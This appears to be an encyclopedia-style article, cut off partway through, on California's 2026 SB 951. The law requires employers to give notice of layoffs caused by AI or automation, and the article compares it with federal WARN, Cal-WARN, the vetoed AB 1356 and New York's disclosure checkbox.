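# California SB 951 and advance notice of layoffs caused by AI

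## Layoff notice in California before SB 951

Senate Bill 951 (SB 951) is a 2026 California law on layoffs caused by artificial intelligence (AI). The bill that State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced on February 2 would have required employers to give 90 days' written notice before AI or other automation eliminated the jobs of 25 or more workers, or of a quarter of the workforce if that was fewer. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a narrower version on September 30. It keeps the state's existing 60-day notice period and 50-worker threshold, and requires employers to say in the notice when AI or automation is a substantial cause of the layoffs.

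SB 951 took almost seven months to get from introduction to its final vote, according to LegiScan's *CA SB951* (2026). In that time it shrank from a free-standing statute to a few additions to an existing California law, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), a law firm's note to employers, lists the existing law's coverage thresholds, notice period and penalties as unchanged, so the older rules still determine which employers must give notice and what they pay if they don't.

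### What a notice is for

A layoff notice is a letter that an employer must send a set number of days before cutting jobs on a large scale. It gives workers time to look for another job or start retraining while they are still being paid, and it gives public agencies time to get help to the workplace before people leave. The federal regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), state both purposes. The California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026) repeated the first almost word for word in its April analysis of SB 951.

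The Congressional Research Service's 2013 primer, *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*, notes that the federal law neither authorizes nor funds training, despite the word "retraining" in its title. Workers have to find training through other programs.

In California, employers send the notice to the workers and to the California Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs unemployment insurance, disability and paid family leave and collects job market data. They also send copies to local elected officials and to the local workforce development board, which helps people find work through the area's job centers. After EDD processes a notice, local staff contact the employer to arrange Rapid Response, in which teams help workers search for jobs, offer training and explain unemployment benefits. EDD also publishes reports of the notices it receives, with yearly files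 going back to July 2014. EDD does not enforce the law, and it refers anyone who suspects a violation to the Department of Industrial Relations, which includes the Labor Commissioner's office.

Layoff notices mostly cover logistics. Under federal regulations, notices to nonunion workers must state whether the job loss is permanent or temporary, when it will happen, whom to call, and whether there are "bumping rights", which let senior employees who lose their jobs take those of junior colleagues. Notices to government agencies must also include the site's address, the schedule of departures and the number of people affected under each job title. Employers must give the best information they have at the time, but small inadvertent errors do not count as violations. California requires everything on the federal list and has added to it, most recently with details of job services and food assistance,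 which have been required since January 2026.

### Federal and state law side by side

Two statutes require these notices. The older is the federal *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act*, or WARN Act, which became law in 1988 without President Ronald Reagan's signature, fifteen years after the first bill on the subject. It still requires 60 days' notice. In 2007 the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise the period to 90 days, but the Senate took no action on it.

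California's statute, Cal-WARN, has been in force since 2003 and covers smaller employers and smaller layoffs than the federal law. Many companies fall under both laws, and the two notice periods run at the same time. The table is based on the statutes and a comparison chart from the California Employment Development Department.

| | Federal WARN Act | Cal-WARN |
|---|---|---|
| Employer size | 100 or more employees, leaving out part-timers and recent hires; or 100 or more who together work at least 4,000 hours a week | A "covered establishment": an industrial or commercial facility that employs, or employed in the past 12 months, 75 or more people, full-time or part-time |
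| Triggering events | Closing of a site, or of a unit within it, that costs 50 or more full-time workers their jobs within 30 days; layoff of 50 to 499 full-time workers at one site within 30 days, if they make up at least 33% of its full-time workforce; layoff of 500 or more, whatever the share | Mass layoff of 50 or more employees within 30 days, whatever the share; end of all or most operations, whatever the number of workers; relocation of all or most operations 100 miles or more away; relocation of a call center to a foreign country |
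| Notice period | 60 days | 60 days |
| Recipients | Each affected worker, or the union where there is one; the state's rapid response agency; the chief elected official of one local government (if there are several, the one that collects the most tax from the employer) | Each affected worker; EDD; the local workforce development board; the chief elected official of every city and county where the event occurs |
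| Exceptions | Natural disaster; business circumstances that the employer could not reasonably foresee; a search for capital or business that might save the site (closings only); the end of a temporary project; strikes and lockouts; some offers of transfer | Physical calamity or act of war; a search for capital or business, with documents to the state (closings and relocations only); the end of a project in broadcasting, film, construction, drilling, logging or mining; seasonal jobs |

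The federal percentage test excludes some layoffs that Cal-WARN covers. If a company employs 200 full-time staff at one California office and lays off 60 of them in a month, the federal act does not apply because 30% of the workforce is below its 33% threshold. Cal-WARN does apply, because 60 is above its threshold of 50 and it has no percentage test. State law is also stricter about short layoffs. It defines a layoff as a separation "for lack of funds or lack of work" and sets no minimum length, while the federal act excludes temporary layoffs of six months or less.

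The federal act is harder to avoid by staggering layoffs, because it adds together smaller rounds of cuts over any 90 days unless the employer can show that they had separate causes. Cal-WARN's definition of a mass layoff covers only a 30-day period, so a company that laid off 20 people a month could stay under the threshold indefinitely.

California also has no general exception for unforeseeable business circumstances. Federal law already had one when the pandemic began, but Californian companies could use it under state law only after Governor Newsom issued an executive order in March 2020, according to *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a guide for employers by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw. Even under the federal act, a company probably could not use this exception for a switch to AI. The regulations describe something sudden and outside the employer's control, such as the loss of a major client,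 whereas a company plans and chooses to automate.

For unionized workers, federal law lets an employer notify only the union. In *WARN Act Notice Content and Recipients*, the California Chamber of Commerce tells employers to notify each worker individually as well, because of state law.

Many people get no notice under either statute. A firm that has never had more than 60 staff can dismiss all of them without notice. Neither law covers ordinary government bodies or independent contractors, and SB 951's proposal to include them became a point of contention. FindLaw's *California's New Plant Shutdown/Mass Layoff Law* called the state's 75-person threshold ambiguous, because the statute counts "persons" but defines an "employee" as someone with at least six months' employment in the past twelve. EDD's chart uses the narrower reading and counts only people who meet the six-month requirement.

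### What skipping the notice costs

An employer that orders a mass layoff without notice owes each affected worker back pay and the value of lost benefits, including medical bills that the company's health plan would have covered. Back pay is based on the worker's final pay rate or average rate over the last three years, whichever is higher. Both laws calculate the amount owed over the period of the violation, up to 60 days or half the number of days the worker was employed, whichever is shorter. Late notice reduces the amount, so a worker who got 40 days' notice can claim for the missing 20.

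The Congressional Research Service notes that the "half the days" rule matters only for people with fewer than 120 days in the job. It should hardly ever matter in California, because Cal-WARN counts someone as an "employee" only if they have been employed for at least six of the past twelve months, and half of six months is more than 60 days.

An employer may also owe a civil penalty of up to $500 for each day of the violation. Under the section reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, the penalty is for failing to notify EDD, the local board and the elected officials, and it does not depend on how many people lose their jobs. The employer avoids the penalty if it pays the workers what it owes them within three weeks of ordering the layoff. The federal act has a matching penalty for failing to notify the local government, with the same three-week exception.

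In the example of the 200-person office, suppose the company tells nobody in advance, and each of the 60 workers earns $200 a day and has been there for more than a year. The civil penalty is at most 60 days × $500, or $30,000. Back pay depends on which days count. The Congressional Research Service reads the federal act as counting working days, of which there are about 43 in 60 calendar days. If Cal-WARN counts the same way, the company owes 60 workers × 43 days × $200, or $516,000. If every calendar day counts, it owes $720,000. It also owes lost benefits. Back pay is by far the larger cost, since the maximum civil penalty is only $500 per worker, or two and a half days' wages.

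The $516,000 is also what the company would have paid in wages if it had given notice and kept everyone on for the 60 days, but then it would have had their work in return. A company that wants people out at once can in effect pay them instead of giving notice, and if it pays within three weeks, it doesn't owe the $30,000 either. The workers do reasonably well under this arrangement, but the agencies lose the time to prepare that notice would have given them.

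Workers, their union or a local government must sue to enforce the federal act, and they can do so in federal court for themselves or for everyone in the same position. The U.S. Department of Labor writes the regulations but cannot investigate or prosecute violations. A judge can award money but cannot stop the layoff, and can reduce the award if the employer acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to think it was complying. The same kinds of plaintiff can sue under Cal-WARN in California courts. Cal-WARN provides for attorney's fees only when the plaintiff wins, whereas a federal court may award them to either side.

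A state official, the California Labor Commissioner, can also enforce the layoff notice law. The commissioner's office describes its ordinary work as combating wage theft, protecting workers from retaliation and telling employees about their rights. FindLaw's text of the statute lets the commissioner examine an employer's books, investigate a suspected violation, order temporary relief in the meantime and issue citations.

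How often employers comply is hard to know, partly because the federal government keeps no central record of notices. The best estimate that the Congressional Research Service cites comes from a 2003 report by Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, who matched state notices against federal layoff data. They could tie only 717 of 5,349 notices (13%) to a particular mass layoff or closing. They also found 1,257 events that seemed to require a notice but had none on file. If the matching was sound, employers gave notice in little more than a third of the cases where they should have. These figures are national and more than twenty years old, so they are weak evidence about California today, but they give some reason not to treat the notices on file as a full count of layoffs.

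### No duty to give the reason

Neither law required employers to say why they were cutting jobs. The closest requirement is in the federal regulations, under which an employer that gives less than 60 days' notice must briefly explain why the notice is short. Cal-WARN does single out job losses caused by moving a call center abroad. A company that makes such a move without notice loses access to state grants, state-guaranteed loans and tax credits for five years. A company that keeps the call center where it is but uses software to handle the calls comes under the ordinary rules.

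Existing law required advance notice of certain layoffs but did not require employers to identify those driven by AI or automation, according to the July analysis of SB 951 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). EDD could learn from a notice that 60 customer service agents in one city would lose their jobs on a given date, but not whether sales had fallen, the work had moved to another state or a chatbot had taken it over. Employers could volunteer the reason, since the regulations allow extra information that workers might find useful. Reyes argued for the bill on this basis, telling the Senate labor committee that companies were already citing AI for layoffs and hiring freezes while policymakers lacked reliable data on the full impact.

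## Attempts to lengthen notice and to ask about AI, 2023 to 2025

Others had already tried the two main ideas in Reyes's bill, giving workers longer notice and requiring employers to state a reason for layoffs. California's Legislature passed a bill to lengthen the notice period in 2023, but Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 New York began asking employers whether automation had contributed to their layoffs. No employer has said yes in the counts published since then.

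### AB 1356 and the 2023 veto

Assemblymember Matt Haney wrote Assembly Bill 1356 (AB 1356) in response to the technology layoffs of 2022, and nothing in it concerned AI. Twitter had laid off 3,700 employees that November. The bill's sponsors, a group of unions and worker advocates, said that another 4,400 people who worked for Twitter through contractors also lost their jobs and went home with nothing, because the notice laws leave out many contract workers. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Relocations, terminations, and mass layoffs* (2023), the April version of the bill would have changed Cal-WARN in these ways:

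- Employers would have had to give 90 days' notice instead of 60, and the maximum back pay for missing notice would have risen to 90 days as well.
- Workers supplied by a labor contractor would have counted as employees of the client company once they had worked there for at least six of the past twelve months.
- A "covered establishment" could have been a group of locations anywhere in California. Remote workers who reported to a covered establishment would have counted toward a mass layoff.
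- Employers could no longer have made workers sign away legal claims, or promise not to criticize the company, to get money that Cal-WARN already guaranteed them.

The Twitter layoffs also prompted the ban on waivers. The California Labor Federation said Elon Musk promised laid-off staff 60 days' pay to satisfy the notice law but asked them to give up their right to sue in return. In the example of the 200-person office, where each worker was owed 43 days' pay at $200 a day, the company would in effect be buying each waiver with $8,600 it already owed.

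Supporters of 90 days' notice argued that people needed the extra month because more than 33% of Californians did not have three months of savings for basic necessities. The California Chamber of Commerce, leading a coalition of 21 organizations, replied that earlier notice could hurt workers. It argued that the earlier employers have to name the people they will lay off, the less they know about how many jobs they will cut. Employers who feared liability would therefore warn too many people, some of whom would leave for other jobs unnecessarily. This worry is reasonable, but it applies to some degree to any notice period, since each one requires employers to decide before they have full information.

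At a hearing in July 2023, Haney agreed to cut the notice period to 75 days, to count contract workers only if they had worked at least 60 hours, and to require notice to local officials only when 50 or more people at a single location were affected. The Assembly gave its final approval on September 12 by 62 votes to 15, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1356*. The bill that reached the governor therefore required 75 days' notice, although the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement later described it as requiring 90 days in its analysis of SB 951.

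Newsom (2023), in *AB 1356 VETO*, gave two reasons for rejecting the bill on October 8. One was that it covered contract workers. If a company ends its contract with a cleaning firm, the firm might dismiss the cleaners or send them to another client, and the company may have no way of knowing which. Newsom called the inclusion of contract workers "laudable in its intent" but did not want to make client companies liable for job losses they could not foresee.

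Newsom also objected to grouping locations across the state. A restaurant chain that closed one branch in San Diego and cut staff at another in Sacramento, for unrelated reasons, could have had to count those layoffs together. He doubted that this fit the purpose of Cal-WARN, which he described as protecting local communities and allowing a rapid response to shocks to a local economy. Haney's July amendment had dealt with part of the problem by limiting the notices sent to local officials, but the chain would still have had to notify its workers and the state.

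Newsom mentioned the longer notice period in describing the bill and did not object to it. That is weak evidence that he would have accepted 75 days, let alone 90, because his other objections were enough for him to veto the bill. He invited Haney to work with his administration on another solution. The Legislature did not override the veto, and struck it from the file in February 2024.

### New York's question about automation

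New York already required 90 days' notice of large layoffs, whatever their cause. Its law covers private employers with at least 50 full-time employees in the state. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes a mass layoff as one that affects at least 25 full-time employees who make up at least 33% of the site's workforce, or at least 250 full-time employees regardless of their share. The job losses must last more than six months.

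In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul announced that these employers would also have to disclose when layoffs were related to AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) reported that New York would be the first state to use its layoff notice law in this way, and warned that employers might be reluctant to admit AI's role. Littler pointed out that the proposal included no guidance on how employers should present the information or what the state would do with it.

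In March 2025, the New York Department of Labor added a checkbox to its layoff notice form for employers to mark if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers who mark it must name the technology. The change drew little attention at first. TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose When Layoffs Are Due to AI* credited Bloomberg with the first major report on it, which came about three months later.

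Lawyers disagree about whether employers have to answer the question. Gutstein and Uddin call the checkbox mandatory. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth notes in *New York WARN Act* (National Law Review, 2026) that New York never amended the statute to include the question, so employers may doubt that they have to answer it.

This also makes it hard to say what an employer risks by answering falsely. The statute does not mention the question, so it sets no specific penalty for a false answer, and an employer that sends its notice on time with the box unmarked has still told the workers and the state about the layoffs. Knowingly filing a false document with a public office is a crime in New York, but a prosecutor would have to show that the company knew automation had contributed and understood that it had to say so, which would be difficult because the question is so loosely worded.

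Nearly a year after the change, New York had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 workers. None of them listed AI as the reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. Hunton reported the same result in May 2026. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), a Newsweek article published on December 3, also reported no notices citing AI. But it refers to "the year since" the change, so it may repeat the spring figure and is not clear evidence about later months.

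Opponents of SB 951 cited the New York result. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that employers had filed more than 160 notices under New York's "AI WARN law" and had attributed none of them "solely" to AI. In fact, about 160 employers had filed more than 750 notices. The word "solely" also understates the result, because Hunton describes a question about whether automation contributed to the layoffs, and no employer said that it had.

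### How to interpret the lack of yes answers

One possibility is that AI caused very few large layoffs in New York. The employers gave ordinary reasons, such as economic conditions, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, a sale or a relocation. If all 162 employers answered honestly, automation probably played a part at fewer than about 2% of the companies making such layoffs. If the true share were 2%, the chance of finding none among 162 would be about 4%. If it were 5%, the chance would be about 1 in 4,000.

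The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, posting as random walker, cites New York's disclosure rule as one of several pieces of evidence for "AI-washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. A Resume.org survey of 1,000 American hiring managers, which the Assembly committee cited, provides some support for this. In it, 59% admitted emphasizing AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders".

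But the survey also gives a reason to distrust the form. If managers choose their explanation to suit the audience, they may well tell investors about AI and tell a state labor department about economic conditions. Marking the box brings an employer no benefit, and it might bring questions from the union, the press or legislators. Employers elsewhere do attribute job cuts to AI. Giella cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in which AI accounted for 21% of the job cuts announced in the United States in the first eleven months of 2026. Announcements and notices measure different things, and a few very large companies can dominate the announced total, but a gap between 21% and zero is hard to explain by these differences alone.

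The form's wording may explain part of it. New York has not made clear what counts as "technological innovation or automation", or whether the technology has to be the only reason for the layoffs. Hunton describes the question as being about a contributing factor, while Government Technology describes AI as one of the reasons employers must choose from. An employer that thinks it is picking a main reason would have little cause to pick automation if sales were also down.

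Some layoffs would be hard to classify even with a clear form. Oracle laid off about 30,000 people in March 2026 to help pay for AI infrastructure, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. AI was a reason for those layoffs, but a company in that position could truthfully say that no software had taken over the work. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, expects little from the checkbox until New York explains what it covers and whether employers must answer.

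The box covers every kind of automation, including warehouse machinery and self-service checkouts, which were replacing workers long before chatbots. It would be surprising if none of this had contributed to any of 750 notices, so at least some employers probably misread the question or avoided it. The count is therefore better evidence about the form than about AI. It does not show whether employers lied or how many AI layoffs they left out. Estimating that number would require comparing the notices with companies' internal plans, or at least with what the same companies said in public about the same cuts.

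The published reasons are also little help in determining whether technology was involved. New York's public dashboard lists a reason for each notice, but Money Tracker Daily's *Weil, Gotshal & Manges Layoffs in New York* (2026), an automated copy of the state's data, gives the reason for a closure affecting 731 workers only as "Other".

Employers don't have to file the form for small layoffs. In July 2026, the New York State Nurses Association blamed AI for the loss of 12 nurses' jobs at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx (TechSpot, *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*, 2026). Even if the union is right, 12 is less than half the number that would require a notice. The form would also miss companies that replace people gradually, whether a few at a time or by not filling vacancies.

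### Bills to strengthen New York's reporting

New York legislators proposed several ways of getting better answers from employers. In January 2026 State Senator Jeremy Cooney introduced a bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), that would add the disclosure to the layoff notice statute. The bill would settle whether employers have to answer, but not necessarily what counts as automation.

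The proposed "automation displacement protection act", which Hunton described in May, goes much further. Employers with 50 or more full-time employees in the state would have to describe the tasks they were automating and name the supplier of the AI system. Affected workers would get a 90-day transition period with continued work, continued wages or a place in a retraining program. Willful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day, and an employer could lose access to state grants, loans and tax incentives for five years. The bill would apply when technology caused the job losses "in whole or in substantial part", so an employer could not avoid it by citing a minor additional cause.

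The Legislature passed a third bill, the AI Labor Information Act, in a rush of votes at the end of its session in June 2026, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The bill would replace the one-off question with an annual report from publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees. They would have to report how many workers AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut, which vacancies they had left unfilled because of it, and how many jobs it had created, the sponsors say in the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The reports would include gradual cuts and hiring freezes that never lead to a layoff notice.

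The reports would be due by March 1 each year. A company that failed to comply could face fines of up to $500 a day after a 90-day period to correct the problem, according to a Chinese-language summary for Taiwanese businesses by 林 (2026), *紐約州兩項AI法案將生效 企業恐面臨生成式AI與勞工報告新規*. Employers would still have to judge which changes were "because of AI", so the bill would do more to clarify whether they must answer than how they should answer. In early September, lawmakers were still pressing Hochul to act on the bill, Fingerlakes1.com reported in *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

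### SB 617 and California's longer notice

California also changed its layoff notice in 2025. Senate Bill 617 (SB 617), by State Senator Jesse Arreguín, deals with help for workers after a layoff and did not add a question about AI like New York's. According to the law firm K&L Gates (2025), employers must now state whether they plan to arrange services, such as a rapid response orientation, through the local workforce development board, through someone else, or not at all. An employer that chooses to arrange services must do so within 30 days of the date of the notice.

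SB 617 requires an employer to disclose its choice about services for laid-off workers, but does not require it to provide any. Even an employer that plans no services must include a set paragraph in its layoff notice about the help available at the state's job centers. The notice must also describe CalFresh, California's food assistance program, with a helpline number and a link, and give a working email address and telephone number for the company.

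None of these items concerns the reason for the layoffs. The rules California adopted in 2025 on AI at work dealt with software that makes or assists decisions about people. Regulations that took effect that October made it unlawful to use such software in ways that discriminate against applicants or employees, including when choosing whom to lay off. Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney that would have required employers to tell workers when they used such software. At the end of the year, employers still did not have to disclose that they were laying people off because software could do their work.

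## The 90-day bill introduced in February 2026

State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, a Democrat from Colton, introduced SB 951 on February 2, 2026, as the California Worker Technological Displacement Act. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, which in California means that it proposed the bill and campaigned for it.

The federation also backed SB 947, which Senator McNerney introduced the same day. The bill was a new version of SB 7, which Newsom had vetoed, and would bar employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). At a news conference that month, the federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, said Newsom would face questions about AI and the technology industry after he left California politics. A news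 report excerpted in the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers* interpreted her remark as a warning about his presidential ambitions.

Reyes amended SB 951 on March 26, before its first committee hearing. The amendments narrowed the definition of an AI layoff but kept the 90-day notice period and the 25-worker threshold.

### The case for the bill

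Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes wanted the bill to give workers time and to give the state data, and she stated both aims in her office's May release, *Senator Reyes Issues Statement on Executive Order relating to Artificial Intelligence*. In the April analysis by the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, she argued that AI differs from earlier technology because it can "automate entire occupations almost overnight", so that the government responds only after people have lost their livelihoods. She later told Capitol Weekly, in *Shaping AI’s effect on employment in California*, that workers could use the time to look for jobs or retrain, and that earlier warning would help EDD direct its existing programs to the places that needed them.

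The federation made a similar argument about speed. It added that assembly-line machinery had affected factories, whereas employers in many industries were now automating office tasks at the same time. It listed announced layoffs and cited research by two AI companies. Anthropic had found that 43% of the use of its model Claude was for automating tasks. OpenAI had studied 44 occupations, from lawyers to clerks, and concluded that its most advanced models could do many of their tasks 100 times faster and more cheaply than people.

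Neither figure measures lost jobs. Someone who has Claude write a routine report has automated a task but may well keep the job. OpenAI's comparison shows why an employer might want to replace people, but not how many employers have done so. The federation partly anticipated this objection, writing that employers were adopting AI even where its abilities were exaggerated, and that the remaining staff then had to work harder to make up for what it could not do. If that is right, studies of what AI can do don't reliably show what employers are doing with it, which is a reason to collect the data.

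The bill's two aims, protecting workers and collecting data, call for different rules. An extra 30 days of notice helps workers, but EDD would learn the same facts from a 60-day notice. Data collection benefits from covering as many employers as possible and asking them detailed questions about the technology, but most of the answers would be of little use to someone looking for a new job. Much of the bill's breadth makes more sense as a way to gather data than as a way to protect workers.

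### Who counted as an employer and a worker

The original announcement, excerpted in Ground News' *Senator Reyes Unveils SB 951 Requiring 90-Day Notice to Workers* (2026), described the bill as modeled on Cal-WARN. But the February text, reproduced by CalMatters, applied to employers with "any number of workers", whereas Cal-WARN applies only to those with 75 or more employees. Some early accounts missed this difference. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026), a law firm's note published the day after the bill was introduced, said that SB 951 would have the same 75-employee threshold as Cal-WARN.

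The bill also covered public employers, which neither existing notice law does. The February text listed the state's executive, legislative and judicial branches, cities, counties and special districts, including school districts. The March amendments added charter cities and counties, the University of California, the California State University and community college districts. Gonzalez told Capitol Weekly that the state needed accurate data on jobs lost to AI in the public and private sectors.

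The Senate labor committee's staff thought it made sense to include small firms, because employers of all sizes could use AI. But they pointed out that small employers have limited human resources staff, and asked whether the bill should set a minimum employer size.

The bill defined a "worker" as anyone the employer had employed or contracted for at least six of the previous twelve months, including part-timers and independent contractors but not seasonal staff, volunteers or interns. Gonzalez, who as an Assembly member wrote the state's 2019 law on who counts as an independent contractor, said the target was companies with huge numbers of contractors whom they treat like employees, not employers with one or two. The text made no such distinction, so a shop with two long-serving freelancers would have had to count both.

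The February bill also covered the "technological termination of contract", meaning the end of a contract for workers or services because AI or other automation had replaced people. A bank that replaced an outside call center with a chatbot would have had to give notice, even though another company employed the call center's workers. The March amendments removed this rule, although the phrase remained in a few places by mistake, and individual contractors still counted.

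Newsom's objection to covering contract workers in AB 1356 is weaker against the February bill, because a bank that replaces a call center with software knows why it is ending the contract. But the bank may not know which of the call center's staff will lose their jobs, so it could not easily tell who should get a notice.

### The trigger

The bill required employers to give notice before a technological displacement affecting 25 or more workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever was less. The threshold was therefore 25 workers for employers with 100 or more, and lower for smaller employers: 10 workers in a firm of 40, and one in a firm of four. The law firm Ogletree Deakins called the same threshold in a later version of the bill "notably low".

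The bill counted positions eliminated within any 12-month period, so a company that laid off 20 people a month to stay under Cal-WARN's 30-day threshold would have passed the bill's threshold of 25 in its second month. Suppose, however, that a company automated 15 jobs in January without expecting to cut more, then decided in the summer to automate another 10. The total would reach 25 only after the first 15 people had left, and the bill did not explain whether the company had broken the law by failing to warn them.

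The trigger also did not limit the count to one workplace, which was Newsom's other objection to AB 1356. Counting across workplaces was easier to justify in Reyes's version, because a company that installs the same software in ten branches has made one decision. But the bill did not require the layoffs to have a common cause beyond automation. It also did not define "workforce", so an employer could not be sure whether the 25% referred to its Californian staff or all its staff, or whether to include contractors.

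The February definition also covered cuts in hours equal to at least 25% of "total workforce time". A firm that used software to cut everyone's week from 40 hours to 30 would have qualified without dismissing anyone. The March amendments limited the definition to eliminated positions. A company could still eliminate a position and move the worker to another job there, and employers complained that they might have to send layoff notices without laying anyone off.

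### How large a part AI had to play

The causation standard also changed in March. The February version covered job losses "caused in whole or in substantial part by the introduction of" AI or other automated technology. The March version covered losses caused "in whole or primarily" by such technology "replacing or automating those employment positions".

Suppose a company cuts 30 support jobs because a chatbot now answers many of the questions and because it has lost a large customer. If the chatbot accounted for roughly 40% of the decision, the February text would probably have required notice, since 40% is a substantial part. The March text would not have, because the lost customer was the main cause. Companies rarely assign percentages to their reasons, so the March wording would have made it easier for an employer with two plausible reasons to cite the one that required no notice.

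The other change dealt with layoffs like Oracle's, in which a company cuts jobs to pay for AI infrastructure. Someone might have argued that the "introduction" of AI caused those job losses, but it is much harder to argue that AI replaced or automated the positions.

The bill did not define "other automated technology," so the phrase appeared to cover warehouse robots and self-service checkouts. It used the general definition of AI that California had adopted in 2024, a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. Either kind of technology could trigger the notice requirement, so an employer could not have avoided it by arguing that its software was too simple to be AI.

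### Two employers outside Cal-WARN's mass-layoff rule

Suppose a firm of 40 people replaces 10 customer service agents with a chatbot, and a firm of 400, all at one office, replaces 30 people in accounts with software. The technology is the only reason for the layoffs, and each worker replaced earns $200 a day and has been there for more than a year. The table applies the March text to both firms. Back pay covers 60 calendar days, or about 43 working days, and excludes lost benefits.

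| | Firm of 40 replacing 10 people | Firm of 400 replacing 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| Cal-WARN's mass-layoff rule | Does not apply: fewer than 75 people at the facility | Does not apply: fewer than 50 layoffs |
| SB 951's threshold | 10 workers (25% of 40) | 25 workers |
| 90 days' notice under SB 951 | Yes | Yes |
| Right of first bid and ban on discharge | No | Yes |
| Maximum back pay if the firm gave no notice | $86,000 | $258,000 |
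| Maximum civil penalty for 90 days without notice | $45,000 | $45,000 |

To close the 10 jobs on September 1, the smaller firm would have had to send its notices by June 3. Its 10 job losses are exactly at the 25% threshold. If one of the agents was leaving because the firm had lost a client, only nine job losses would be due to the chatbot, or 22.5% of the workforce, and the firm would owe no notice. The larger firm would have to attribute six of its 30 job losses to another cause to get below 25. Small employers would therefore have had the most to gain from attributing job losses to causes other than AI, and the state would have had the least public information to check their explanations.

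The fixed daily penalty also comes to $4,500 per lost job at the smaller firm, compared with $1,500 at the larger one.

### What the employer had to disclose

Part of the notice resembled an ordinary layoff notice. It had to give the address of the workplace, a contact at the company, the dates of the job losses and whether they were permanent. The rest concerned the technology:

- the number, job classification and location of the layoffs "substantially due" to AI, and the tasks that AI would take over
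- the AI system or other technology responsible, and the companies that developed, sold or leased it
- the "justification for, and purpose of," using the AI tool
- from March, whether retraining was available for other jobs at the company

These questions required much more detail than New York's checkbox. A California employer would have had to describe the change well enough for someone else to judge whether the explanation made sense. A notice from the firm of 40 might have named the chatbot and its vendor, listed password resets and refund requests as the automated tasks, and given lower costs as the reason. With enough of these notices, EDD could have identified which products were replacing which kinds of work.

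Employers' answers would have varied because the bill gave them no standard list of technologies or reasons, and "to improve efficiency" might have satisfied the requirement to justify the system. The wording was also inconsistent. The March text required an employer to send a notice if AI was the primary cause of layoffs, but then to count the layoffs "substantially" due to AI. The items on the number of layoffs, the automated tasks and the reason for using the technology mentioned only AI, so it was unclear how a warehouse that had installed conventional robots should answer them.

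The bill required employers to send the notice to the workers, EDD and the local workforce board. The February version also required them to send it to the chief elected official of each affected city and county, as Cal-WARN does. The March amendments replaced those officials with city council members and county boards of supervisors. In the city of Los Angeles, that would have meant notifying 15 council members and five supervisors. An employer that also owed a Cal-WARN notice could combine the two.

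EDD would have compiled a quarterly summary for the Legislature with a link to a public database of the individual notices, which would have made the names of AI vendors public. Employers objected that this would expose trade secrets, and Ogletree Deakins advised them to check whether their vendor contracts allowed such disclosures.

### Notice when hiring stops

Some employers replace people without layoffs by not filling jobs when workers leave. The bill created a separate "technology hiring disruption notice" for these cases, to be sent to government bodies but not to workers.

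The February text required advance notice of any reduction in hiring, or end to it, "due to" AI or other automation. This would have been very hard to apply. A company that hired eight programmers instead of ten might have done so because of coding software, interest rates or a disappointing quarter, and would have had to decide which. In March Reyes limited the requirement to a technological cessation in hiring, defined as the permanent end of hiring for an occupation or position "directly and primarily" because automation replaced human workers. The requirement could apply even if the company was growing overall.

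The bill set no minimum number of jobs for requiring notice. If a 12-person accounting firm's only bookkeeper retired and the partners decided to use software instead, they would have had to notify EDD, the local board and local elected officials. They would have had to describe the bookkeeper's tasks, name the software, explain why they were using it and report any new positions that resulted. Without the report of new positions, a count of closed jobs would make the effect of AI look worse than it was.

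The notice was due "when" the employer ended hiring, but a permanent end to hiring is often clear only in hindsight. A company may leave a job unfilled for six months, find that software can handle the work, and never formally decide to stop hiring, so even a conscientious employer might have overlooked the duty. An employer that ignored it also faced little risk, because the bill set no fine for failing to send this notice, and the section on the Labor Commissioner's enforcement powers named only the layoff notice requirement.

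### First bid and the ban on discharge

The bill gave employers with more than 100 workers two further duties. The first was to give each displaced worker a "right of first bid on other positions with the employer". The phrase suggests that the company had to consider the displaced worker before other candidates, but not that it had to hire that person. The bill did not specify how long the right lasted, whether the worker had to be qualified, or who had priority if several displaced workers wanted the same job. It also did not explain how the right fitted with union contracts that already ranked workers by seniority.

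In the firm of 400, the 30 people from accounts could have bid for openings in sales or purchasing. But a company automating several departments at once might have had few openings, and those might have required skills the displaced workers lacked.

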